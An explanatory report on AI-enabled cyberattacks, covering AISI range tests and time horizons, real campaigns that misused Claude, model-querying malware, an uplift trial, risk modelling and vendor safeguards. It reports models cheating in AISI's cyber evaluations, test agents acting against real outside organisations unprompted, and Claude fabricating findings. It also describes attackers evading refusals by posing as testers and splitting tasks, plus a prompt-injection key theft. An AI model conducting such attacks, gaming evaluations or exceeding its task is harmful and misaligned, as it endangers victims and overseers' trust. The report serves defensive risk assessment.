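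Larger token budgets can't keep improving results indefinitely, and some models have already stopped improving within the budgets tested. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that three of five models were still making progress on The Last Ones as they approached 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, apparently because it lacked the skill to go further. The newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score, though it didn't complete every attempt. Spending more on tokens wouldn't have helped either model much under the same set-up, but better tools might have.

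The researchers also found that, on the shorter cyber tasks, newer models solved harder problems, succeeded more consistently when they repeated a task and used fewer tokens. Greater consistency matters most for long attacks, because failures compound over a chain of steps.

Attempting a whole attack on a cyber range is cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that an attempt using 100 million tokens costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, one of a group of open-weight models that trail the best closed models by four to seven months. A better measure for an attacker is the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $85 per attempt, a success costs about $283 if the model succeeds 3 times in 10, and about $142 if it succeeds 6 times in 10. These figures are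 illustrative because Mythos Preview may cost more to run than Opus, but even several times the price would be small compared with a typical ransom.

Longer attacks would cost more because, according to AISI, the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to how long the task would take a skilled person. An agent uses millions of tokens on a task that would take a person an hour, and billions on one that would take a week. A billion tokens would cost about $850 at Opus's price, which a criminal gang could easily afford. Keeping the agent reliable over such a long attack is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

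An attacker can also divide the money among several shorter attempts. If each has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts give an 83% chance that at least one works. This calculation is realistic for a gang that tries five different companies and doesn't mind which one pays. It is less realistic for a state that wants to get into one particular power company, because the second attempt would begin in a network where the first had already broken things or alerted staff. Agents on a cyber range don't have this problem, since each attempt starts afresh.

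### Cyber time horizons

To measure progress over several years, AISI uses a larger set of tasks that each test a narrow skill, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. It defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task at which it has an 80% chance of success. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 16 minutes is the expert's time, and the model might be faster or slower.

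The 80% threshold is fairly strict. Some other measures use 50%, which gives longer horizons because models become less reliable as tasks get longer. AISI also stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, a low limit that lets it compare new models with old ones.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over two years, a horizon of one hour would grow to 8 hours at the slower rate and about 34 hours at the faster one.

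Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than the faster trend predicted. AISI can't yet tell whether they mark a new trend or a single jump. Results from METR, a research group that measures how long a software task AI can complete, provide some independent support for rapid growth. They imply that this length doubles every 4.2 months, although software engineering is a broader skill than hacking.

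The estimates depend heavily on the token limit. In July 2026, AISI put the time horizon of the best models at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released in the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A low limit cuts off attempts at long tasks first, so it hides more of what newer models can do. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, because the longest task in the set took 12 hours when AISI described it in May.

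AISI gives several other reasons for caution:

- Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, so a different choice of long tasks could change the result.
- AISI timed people on just over a third of all tasks and on few of the longest ones. The other lengths are experts' estimates.
- People differ in speed, and a task that is slow for a person may be easy for a model, or the reverse.
- The trend is based on a small number of models. But leaving out any one of them changes the doubling time only to somewhere between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

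The tasks are also now almost too easy to show where the newest models begin to fail. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with the low token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the limit.

The direction of the trend is much better established than its exact speed. Several methods give estimates of the horizon's doubling time in months, and if anything, the low token limit makes the reported horizons too short. But the horizon only describes self-contained tasks like those in AISI's set, so an agent with a 14-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a human intruder could do in 14 hours.

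### What the ranges leave out

AISI's ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network, so they don't test whether AI can use the deceptive emails, stolen passwords or exploits that the gang would need to get into the wholesaler's systems. This gap in the evidence is not reassuring, because a gang can break in itself or buy stolen login details, then hand over to an agent.

The ranges are also small, and their designers built in a route to the target. A real company may have several hundred machines and no guaranteed route. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* says that a complete operation can take an expert weeks or months, compared with the 20 hours that AISI estimates for The Last Ones.

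The absence of defenders is probably more important. The ranges have no security staff and no software that blocks suspicious programs, so an agent can scan every machine and try every password it finds, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. In a company with good monitoring, staff who detected this behaviour could end the attack within minutes by disconnecting the machine and resetting the stolen account. The earlier calculations on retries apply only if nobody interrupts the agent between tries.

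AISI limits its conclusion about Mythos Preview to small, vulnerable and weakly defended company networks where an attacker already has access. It says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. But many real organisations have small, weakly defended networks. Verizon's figures on unpatched flaws suggest that some intruders will find plenty of weaknesses, and a small firm may have nobody watching for alarms at night.

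Some completions may also have relied partly on shortcuts that wouldn't exist in a real network. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

That same month, agents in an AISI test acted against real people and organisations outside the test without being told to, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI had deliberately switched off some safeguards and found no resulting harm, but the incident suggests that AI agents could carry out attacks nobody intended.

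### A test with some defences switched on

Good tests with defenders are expensive, and their results depend on how skilled the defenders are. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers probably need such tests anyway, because AI has become too capable for the simpler settings. AISI is building cyber ranges with active defences.

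*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a test published by a team at Fudan University in China, has eight simulated company networks with 156 machines between them. Only 43 of the machines are part of a route through a network. The other 113 are there to waste the attacker's time, as most machines in a real company would. In four of the networks, the AI agent must also get past defences. Depending on the network, these include antivirus software, honeypots (decoy systems that exist to reveal intruders) and a simulated defender that reacts to noisy scans and repeated failed logins.

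The researchers gave each of six agents an entry point and up to 500 steps or two hours to take over as much of a network as it could. The best agent, which ran GPT-5.5, succeeded at 31.7% of the tasks on average. When the researchers told it about the networks' layout and specific weaknesses, it reached 46.3%. The other five agents averaged between 5.7% and 15.0% without this help.

These scores aren't directly comparable with those from The Last Ones, because success here usually means taking control of one machine, while completing The Last Ones means carrying out the whole attack. The time limits were also tight. The GPT-5.5 agent used about 37 million tokens per attempt, not much more than the minimum any model has needed to complete The Last Ones, and it would probably have done better with a larger budget. The networks with defences also differ from the others in layout and in the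 skills they require, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much the defences reduced the agents' success.

The results varied greatly between networks and between attempts. The best agents took over nearly all of some networks but got no further than the entry point in others. The GPT-5.5 agent failed to break into one service with a standard hacking tool, then succeeded in another attempt by writing its own exploit. Over three attempts, it completed 43.9% of the tasks at least once, well above its average for a single attempt.

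The team also tested breaking in from the internet, the stage that AISI's ranges leave out. It gave the agents 15 real web applications containing 110 flaws, some of them added by the researchers. The GPT-5.5 agent exploited an average of 16.1% of the flaws per attempt. An intruder may need only one flaw, and over three attempts the agent found at least one in 12 of the 15 applications, though not every flaw would give an attacker control of a server. The agent did worst on flaws deep in an application, finding 35% of those that took two actions to reach and 11% of those that took six.

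The agents often failed for the reasons that make whole intrusions hard. They spent a lot of time on machines with no useful weakness, where an experienced intruder would have moved on. In one network, they took over the company's internal wiki but didn't recognise what they had gained, and didn't search it thoroughly for the passwords that led to the next system.

When antivirus software removed a malicious file, the agents could alter the file and quickly regain access, so blocking known malware may delay an agent only briefly. But the agents repeatedly attacked the honeypots, which left warnings in the logs. No employee at the wholesaler has a reason to log in to a decoy server, so a single connection to one would be strong evidence of an intruder. The warning would help only if somebody saw it and could disconnect the affected machines before the agent reached the backups.

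## Real intrusions in which attackers used AI

Testers have AI agents work alone on cyber ranges to measure what they can do without human help, but criminals and spies have no reason to withhold that help. In the best-documented real intrusions, people chose the targets and usually decided what to steal, while a model did much of the work in between. Most public information about these cases comes from the companies whose models the attackers used, especially Anthropic.

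### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed somebody using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations' networks. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into "a handful" of them.

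The operators had built a program that split an intrusion into small jobs, gave each one to a copy of Claude and tracked the results. The copies used ordinary open-source tools to scan networks, test websites and crack passwords. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the operators told it they worked for a security firm and were testing a client's defences. Splitting up the work also helped them avoid refusals, because a request to check whether a password works looks harmless by itself.

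A human operator started an attack by entering the target's name. In one example, Claude then mapped the target's systems, found a weakness, and wrote and tested an exploit. Claude's part of the break-in took one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reading the results and approving the exploit's use. Once inside a network, Claude collected passwords and tried them on other machines. In another example, it spent two to six hours copying account details from a database, creating a hidden account for later use, and sorting the data by intelligence value. An operator then spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to keep.

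Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but this figure is hard to interpret. In both examples the operator worked for only about 5% as long as the model, so Anthropic must be counting something other than time. The estimate also appears to leave out the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part. He thinks the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI.

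Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. AISI tested models from that period on a simulated company network, and none could complete the exercise alone. That result fits an operation where people checked the work at each stage.

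### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's machines, that other organisations can look for on their own networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, added that the attackers used only standard tools, which defenders could already detect. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. Private sharing doesn't let anyone else check Anthropic's account or find out whether they were a victim.

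Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but wanted to know how often people had to intervene and which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools. The company's report doesn't settle either question.

*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) suggests that the model's false claims may explain why so few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. SC Media puts the success rate at roughly 10% to 17% and points out that good defences could also explain the low rate. We can learn little about AI from this rate without knowing how often human teams succeed against similar targets.

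There were doubts about the attribution too. In support of it, Klein pointed to overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and to targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. China's foreign ministry responded that the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American model whose maker was likely to catch it, and suggested that the group wanted to be seen. However, a Russian espionage group later took the same risk, and both groups may have thought that a good model was worth it.

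### The extortion case of August 2025

Before it discovered GTG-1002, Anthropic caught a criminal using Claude Code to steal data and demand money for it. Anthropic (2025) calls the method "vibe hacking", in which the operator gives an agent a general goal and leaves it to work out the commands. The Japan Times (2025) reports that the attacks affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The stolen data included medical and financial records, and the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

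OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* says that the attacker hit all 17 victims within a month. It quotes Klein as saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" and that one person could now do what might once have taken a team. Anthropic's later report on GTG-1002 described the extortion case more modestly, saying that the attacker started with compromised remote-access connections into the victims' networks and that people still closely directed the work. The case is therefore good evidence that AI lets one criminal handle many victims at once, but not that an agent can run an extortion business alone.

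### Five cases from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, so these cases don't show what attackers could do with the strongest models.

| Attacker | Targets | Results |
|---|---|---|
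| Russian espionage group (GTG-20006) | More than 20 organisations, mainly government, defence and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Email from at least eight organisations, software for a drone's vision system, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group (GTG-50014) | Software suppliers and their customers, an airline, an energy company and others | Over a terabyte of data from one technology provider, and data from thousands of organisations through another supplier |
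| Chinese-speaking group (GTG-10007) | About 50 organisations in many sectors | Student data from an education company, access to a retailer's live systems, and citizens' records from a South-East Asian government agency |
| Russian-speaking criminal (GTG-50020) | Hotel-booking and financial technology platforms, then about 30 AI companies | About 26 gigabytes from one victim, and an AI company's keys to several providers' models |
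| French-speaking hacktivist working alone (GTG-50029) | 42 organisations, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks | Access to at least 14 of them, and data on party donors and members |

The Russian group used AI to keep security products from detecting its malware. These products often recognise malware by its signature, a pattern found in a known malicious program. Once defenders have a signature, the attacker has to rebuild the program, which used to take skilled work. The group's AI agents checked whether the malware was being detected and, if so, changed and rebuilt it until it no longer was. The operators mainly refined these automated processes and chose the targets.

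The same group broke into at least three companies that run guest wifi for hotels. It redirected guests' traffic to its own servers, where it tried to get them to install malware, and it took particular interest in people connected with Ukraine. Anthropic notes that Microsoft had described this method in July 2026. Microsoft's description gives some outside support to part of Anthropic's account, but it doesn't confirm what AI contributed.

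The ShinyHunters cases show how AI can speed up theft. One operator's system downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. In another intrusion, the attackers used AI agents for nearly all the work and collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. In a third, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

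The energy company's attackers claimed they could remotely control the current in electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reports this only as a claim. A later section covers an attack on a Mexican water utility and other cases involving physical systems.

The Chinese-speaking group included two undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job. It set up agents to look for flaws in network equipment around the clock. The agents took the equipment's software apart, guessed where it might be weak, wrote exploits and tried them on copies in a lab. One of these processes produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Separate work on a major security product found several flaws, which the group confirmed in its lab. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but says the group's hands-on intrusions were all against victims in China. It is unclear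 who, if anyone, the group was working for.

The attacker GTG-50020 used prompt injection in a real theft. The attacker planted instructions in a system that an AI company used for automated testing, which made it reveal the keys it held. The attacker then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in four days to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak were demonstrations by researchers, so this case is much stronger evidence that criminals can profit from prompt injection.

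The hacktivist used only stolen API keys for a month, which let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. With Claude's help, they developed an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, and used it to create administrator accounts on at least four sites. They also built a search engine that combined the stolen data with earlier leaks, so that anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. They tampered with one site's backups, and restoring them would have let the hacktivist back in.

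Attacks in which the AI acted more autonomously didn't always do more harm. In several of the most serious compromises, a person directed every step. Anthropic also says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new kind of technique. The attackers found some new flaws, but they mostly relied on familiar methods such as phishing, using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched equipment. Ordinary defences still work against these methods if defenders can apply them fast enough.

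### Malware that consults a model while running

Ordinary malware carries its instructions with it. Some newer malware sends a request to an AI model over the internet, gets back code or a command, and runs it. The code can be different each time, which makes it harder to recognise by its signature. The malware can also adapt to what it finds on a device.

Google Threat Intelligence Group describes several examples. HONESTCUE asks Google's Gemini model for code that will help it avoid detection. PROMPTSPY, which infects Android phones, uses Gemini to operate the phone:

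1. The malware makes a list of the buttons and text on the screen, with their positions.
2. It sends the list to a small Gemini model along with a goal.
3. The model replies with an action, such as a tap or a swipe, and the place on the screen to perform it.
4. The malware carries out the action as if a finger had touched the screen.

PROMPTSPY's operators can change its goal, so it could do many things on a phone. The malware can also record a PIN or lock pattern and replay it later. If the owner tries to uninstall it, it covers the "Uninstall" button with an invisible layer that blocks the tap.

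Malware that depends on an outside AI model is vulnerable because the provider can cut off its access. PROMPTSPY's operators planned for this by including a way to replace its access key remotely. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTSPY and found no apps containing the malware in its official store. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that QUIETVAULT, a program that steals passwords, instead checks whether the victim's computer already has AI tools installed and uses them to search for configuration files.

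Google has given differing accounts of how attackers use malware that queries an AI model while it runs. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers were deploying it in active operations, while Google (2025) wrote in a summary the same day that they were experimenting with it. In May 2026 Google's analysts still called the use of AI to disguise malware "often experimental". Malware that queries a model has yet to prove more useful to attackers than malware written by a model beforehand, which needs no connection to a provider. For example, LONGSTREAM, a program linked to Russian attacks on Ukraine, is disguised with harmless code apparently written by a model, including 32 checks of the computer's daylight-saving setting.

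### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

Anthropic's case studies describe unusual attackers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines a broader group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so it probably underrepresents people who asked for little or whom Anthropic caught early.

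The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue has 14 tactics, which are broad aims such as getting into a network or stealing data, and hundreds of techniques for achieving them. The accounts had used AI for all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

| Use of AI | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67% |
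| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 56% |
| Disabling or weakening defences | 55% |
| Moving from machine to machine inside a network | 6.5% |

Most accounts used AI to prepare for attacks, and few used it to move through a victim's network. From the first half of the year to the second, the use of AI to find accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, and its use for automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Its use for developing malware and other tools fell by 12%, and its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. These changes were modest, and the most common techniques stayed much the same.

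The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up ratings for the threat the person posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% to 56.1%, though the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Very few accounts scored at the top of the scale. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) used an earlier version of the same data, in which fewer than 1% of 793 accounts had a high or critical score.

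In this study, the number of techniques for which an account used AI was only weakly correlated with its risk score (0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation in scores. Security analysts have often treated a wide range of techniques as a sign of a skilled, well-funded group. The median account used AI for 16 techniques, which might have suggested such a group five years earlier, but an unskilled person can now ask a model for help with all of them.

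The number of techniques an attacker uses also doesn't show whether the attacker can combine them. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques and got the maximum risk score of 100, but several low-risk accounts used more. GTG-1002 stood out because its framework let Claude go from one stage of an intrusion to the next, and ATT&CK has no category for that.

Moving between machines was a better marker of risk. The 54 accounts that used AI for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. But the scoring gives more weight to such activities, which explains part of the difference.

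### How much intrusion activity involves AI

Reports from AI companies can't show the full extent of attackers' AI use, because each company sees only how people use its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation, so each company may see only part of it. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are mostly about scams and covert influence campaigns, but the company chooses which cases to publish, so this doesn't show that intruders avoid its models.

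AI companies can't see what attackers do with open-weight models they run themselves, or with a private model that a capable state could train. When attackers use a customer's stolen key, the company's records attribute the activity to that customer. Published cases therefore probably make AI-assisted attacks look more sophisticated than they usually are, and miss many of them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how people interpret its findings. In its report on GTG-1002, it argues that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers make it crucial for defence.

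Firms that investigate breaches see a wider range of attacks, but they often can't tell whether AI was involved, because a script that a model wrote may look like any other. Google could only infer AI's role even in the case of the criminals' zero-day.

Verizon's report covers more than 22,000 breaches from incidents between November 2024 and October 2025. It found little sign that AI had made phishing a more common way into networks. Phishing made up 44% of the entry methods that the banned accounts sought AI's help with, but it started 16% of breaches, the same share as the year before. The number of phishing breaches could still have grown if the total number of breaches rose.

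Exploiting software flaws made up 32% of the break-in methods for which the accounts sought AI's help. The share of all breaches that began with an exploited flaw rose from 20% to 31% in a year. Verizon calls this concerning, but its data don't show how much of the rise, if any, AI caused.

Verizon also checked how unusual the AI-assisted techniques were by counting the known malicious programs that already used each one. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique found in one program or none. Attackers were mostly using AI to speed up familiar techniques that defenders already knew how to detect.

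Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, conducted more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. It attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and system failures, and does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI".

Speed alone isn't good evidence of AI either. Some gangs specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another gang. Mandiant found that the median time for this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, mainly because the first gang increasingly installed the second gang's tools during the break-in.

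No reliable figure exists for the share of intrusions that involve AI. News Times' *AI related data breaches surging Verizon report says* (2026) cites the security company CrowdStrike as saying that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% in 2025. The percentage alone doesn't show whether attacks rose from, say, 100 to 189 or from 10,000 to 18,900.

The published cases give only a rough minimum for the share of breaches in which attackers used AI. The extortion case and GTG-1002 together had about 22 known victims, equal to about 0.1% of the breaches in Verizon's data. The true share for 2025 must be higher, possibly much higher, because most attackers who use AI never appear in a case study.

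The minimum for 2026 will also be much higher if it counts every organisation whose data attackers stole. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers took data from thousands of organisations by breaking into a single supplier. Neither Verizon's figures nor Mandiant's cover 2026, and Verizon warned that AI was changing so fast that its assessment might be out of date by publication.

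## Which attackers gain from AI, and what limits their access to it

The attackers in Anthropic's 2026 cases included two undergraduates, a hacktivist working alone and a Russian espionage group. Uplift is how much better an attacker does with AI than without it, and it can take three forms. A beginner may now be able to break into the food wholesaler when they couldn't before. A gang that could already break in may attack ten wholesalers in the time it used to spend on one. A state's hackers may get into a power company that they had never been able to breach.

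Beginners mostly threaten organisations with weak security. A gang that uses AI to attempt more attacks also threatens organisations with decent security, because each extra attempt is another chance for somebody to make a mistake. The strongest attackers pose the greatest threat to national infrastructure, if they want to attack it, but AI may add less to what they can do because they already have skilled staff.

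The published cases mostly show attackers getting more done with AI. One extortionist hit 17 organisations in a month, and Anthropic's Jacob Klein thought the GTG-1002 campaign would have needed about ten people without AI. But it takes an experiment, rather than a case study, to show what the same person would have achieved without a model.

### The RAND trial

AISI commissioned a randomised trial from RAND, an American research institute. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and had 157 participants, some of them novices and others with a technical background. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use AI and the other half could not, so a large difference in results between the groups would probably be due to the AI.

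The participants worked on challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Three of the challenges were attack chains, each covering an attack from start to finish. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

AI had little clear effect on whether people completed a chain. Most of the measured gains were statistically insignificant, meaning chance could easily have produced them. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants.

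The novices gained most on the first questions in a chain. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift because AI seemed to give people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, without making them much better at every later step. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were also not statistically significant, and they leave out everyone who gave up.

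A trial of this size can miss a large effect. Suppose 40 novices had AI and 40 didn't, and 30% of those without it completed the chain. An observed gain of 18 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 21 points, so the true effect could be anything from slightly harmful to a gain of 39 points. The trial therefore shows that AI didn't turn most novices into capable attackers, but not that it failed to help them.

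### What agents changed

The trial tested AI as a chatbot, so participants had to ask the right questions, understand the answers, act on them and work out what had gone wrong. An AI agent does most of this itself.

In April 2026 Sperisen and colleagues, also at RAND, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, including those that nearly everyone in the trial had failed to solve in eight hours. Solving the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the only human help was minimal supervision when a process got stuck. One model also found another model's progress on the same target and used it to save time. A company that doesn't fully clean up after one intruder may therefore make the next one's work easier.

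Within months, this has made the trial's most reassuring result out of date. It is weaker evidence about beginners, because the researchers typing the prompts knew what the challenges involved. The target systems also had known weaknesses and no defenders. A beginner who wants to make money also has to choose a victim, avoid arrest and get paid. Still, anyone who can install a coding agent can now attempt attacks that were beyond most technically trained people in 2025.

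### From uplift to expected harm

The damage from AI-assisted attacks depends on more than whether one person can complete one attack. SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that studies AI risk, has built a model that brings the other factors in. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the harm from a given kind of attack like this:

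expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts each per year × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers calculate the chance of success by dividing an attack into stages and multiplying the chances of getting through each one, given success at the previous stage. The table applies the formula to invented numbers for attacks on large companies.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
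| Attackers | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts each per year | 5 | 10 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | £50m | £50m |
| Expected yearly harm | £100m | £450m |

AI multiplies the first three factors by 1.5, 2 and 1.5, so successful attacks rise from two a year to nine and expected harm rises 4.5 times, to £450m. If only the chance of success had changed, the harm would have risen to £150m. Modest increases in several factors can therefore add more harm than a large increase in one. By the same arithmetic, better security that halved the chance of success to 1.5% would prevent £225m of the £450m.

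### SaferAI's nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues applied the formula to nine kinds of attack. They ranked the attackers by operational capacity (OC), from OC1 for amateurs to OC5 for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The last column shows how late-2025 AI changed expected harm in the model.

| Level | Scenario | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and fraudulent payment requests | Largest rise |
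| OC2 | Data theft and extortion with bought passwords | Rise |
| OC2 | Stealing login details to sell to other criminals | Rise |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails | Rise |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small company | Rise |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a large company | Fall |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site, starting from its office network | Rise |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site, starting from its office network | Rise |
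| OC5 | Espionage with malware that keeps changing its form | Fall |

To get these results, the researchers first estimated each factor without AI from past incidents and threat reports. To estimate how each would change if attackers had an AI that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty, they then approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to take part. The nine made their estimates separately, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. Each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, which was so laborious that the panel covered only ransomware against small companies.

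For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. They also tested it on the panel's scenario. Its probability estimates were close to the panel's, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The panel foresaw a much larger rise in total harm, in some cases by more than a factor of ten, so the model may underestimate the danger in the other scenarios.

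The two falls are probably not real, because Claude's ranges were narrower than the original estimates and left out the rare, very costly attacks that had pulled the average up. The explanation Claude gave was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible.

No single factor explained the rises across the scenarios, and AI didn't consistently favour either weak or strong attackers. The number of attempts was never the biggest factor. Claude's reasons for this included a higher risk of being caught and a lack of equipment for more attacks, but the case of the extortionist with 17 victims in a month suggests that this reasoning is too cautious.

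The comparison of small and large targets was meant to show whether AI lets attackers move up to better-defended victims. Ransomware gangs showed no clear sign of doing so. For infrastructure, stronger AI drew more attackers to large sites than to small ones, but successful attacks rose less at the large sites. There is little better evidence on the strongest attackers, because researchers can't run a realistic trial in which a state's hackers attack real targets with and without AI.

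Murray and colleagues warn against using their exact numbers to make decisions, and offer them so that other experts can say where they disagree. In their model, they leave out any improvement in defences and assume that attackers can use AI without restriction. In the invented example, if safeguards had an even chance of denying attackers all of AI's help, expected harm would be £275m, halfway between the totals with and without that help.

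### Refusals, classifiers and bans

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Refusals slowed them down, but a few extra messages won't deter a determined criminal. The conversation is also a model's only evidence of a user's intent, and a security tester and a thief may make the same request. GTG-1002's operators exploited this by posing as testers.

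A classifier separately checks the traffic and can stop the main model from answering. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifiers to cover both exploiting flaws and other offensive work, such as moving through a network. If they detect such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user gets a notice. In Anthropic's tests, Fable made no progress on offensive cyber tasks with the classifiers blocking its responses, though nobody in those tests tried to get round them.

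External testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, and didn't find one. But AISI made progress towards one in a brief period of testing. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to develop that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. It therefore stores all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, which helps it detect attackers who spread their work over many harmless-looking requests.

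Classifiers also block legitimate work. Anthropic says Fable's classifiers trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, but most users never ask about security, so the rate is probably much higher among professional network defenders.

Companies can also ban accounts, as Anthropic did with the 832 it later studied. A ban interrupts an operation and gives the company a chance to warn the victims. But it comes only after the company notices misuse, and the attacker can return under another name or with a stolen key.

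### Staged release

Anthropic releases the same model in two forms so that it can block attackers and still help defenders. Fable is open to everyone and has the full safeguards. Mythos has some of them removed, and only approved organisations can use it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows. OpenAI likewise gives unrestricted versions of its cyber models only to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners.

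Mythos 5 went first to the partners in Project Glasswing. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can now apply for access through a Cyber Verification Program. The food wholesaler probably has no security team, and small organisations like it may need the most help. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* proposes building the model into security products that hospitals, utilities and others already use, so that they can benefit from it without direct access.

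Wider access also brings more risk, because vetting an organisation doesn't vet everyone who works there, and criminals often steal logins from reputable companies. Anthropic had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos by August 2026, which is mildly encouraging. But the company can report only what it detects, and both models were still new.

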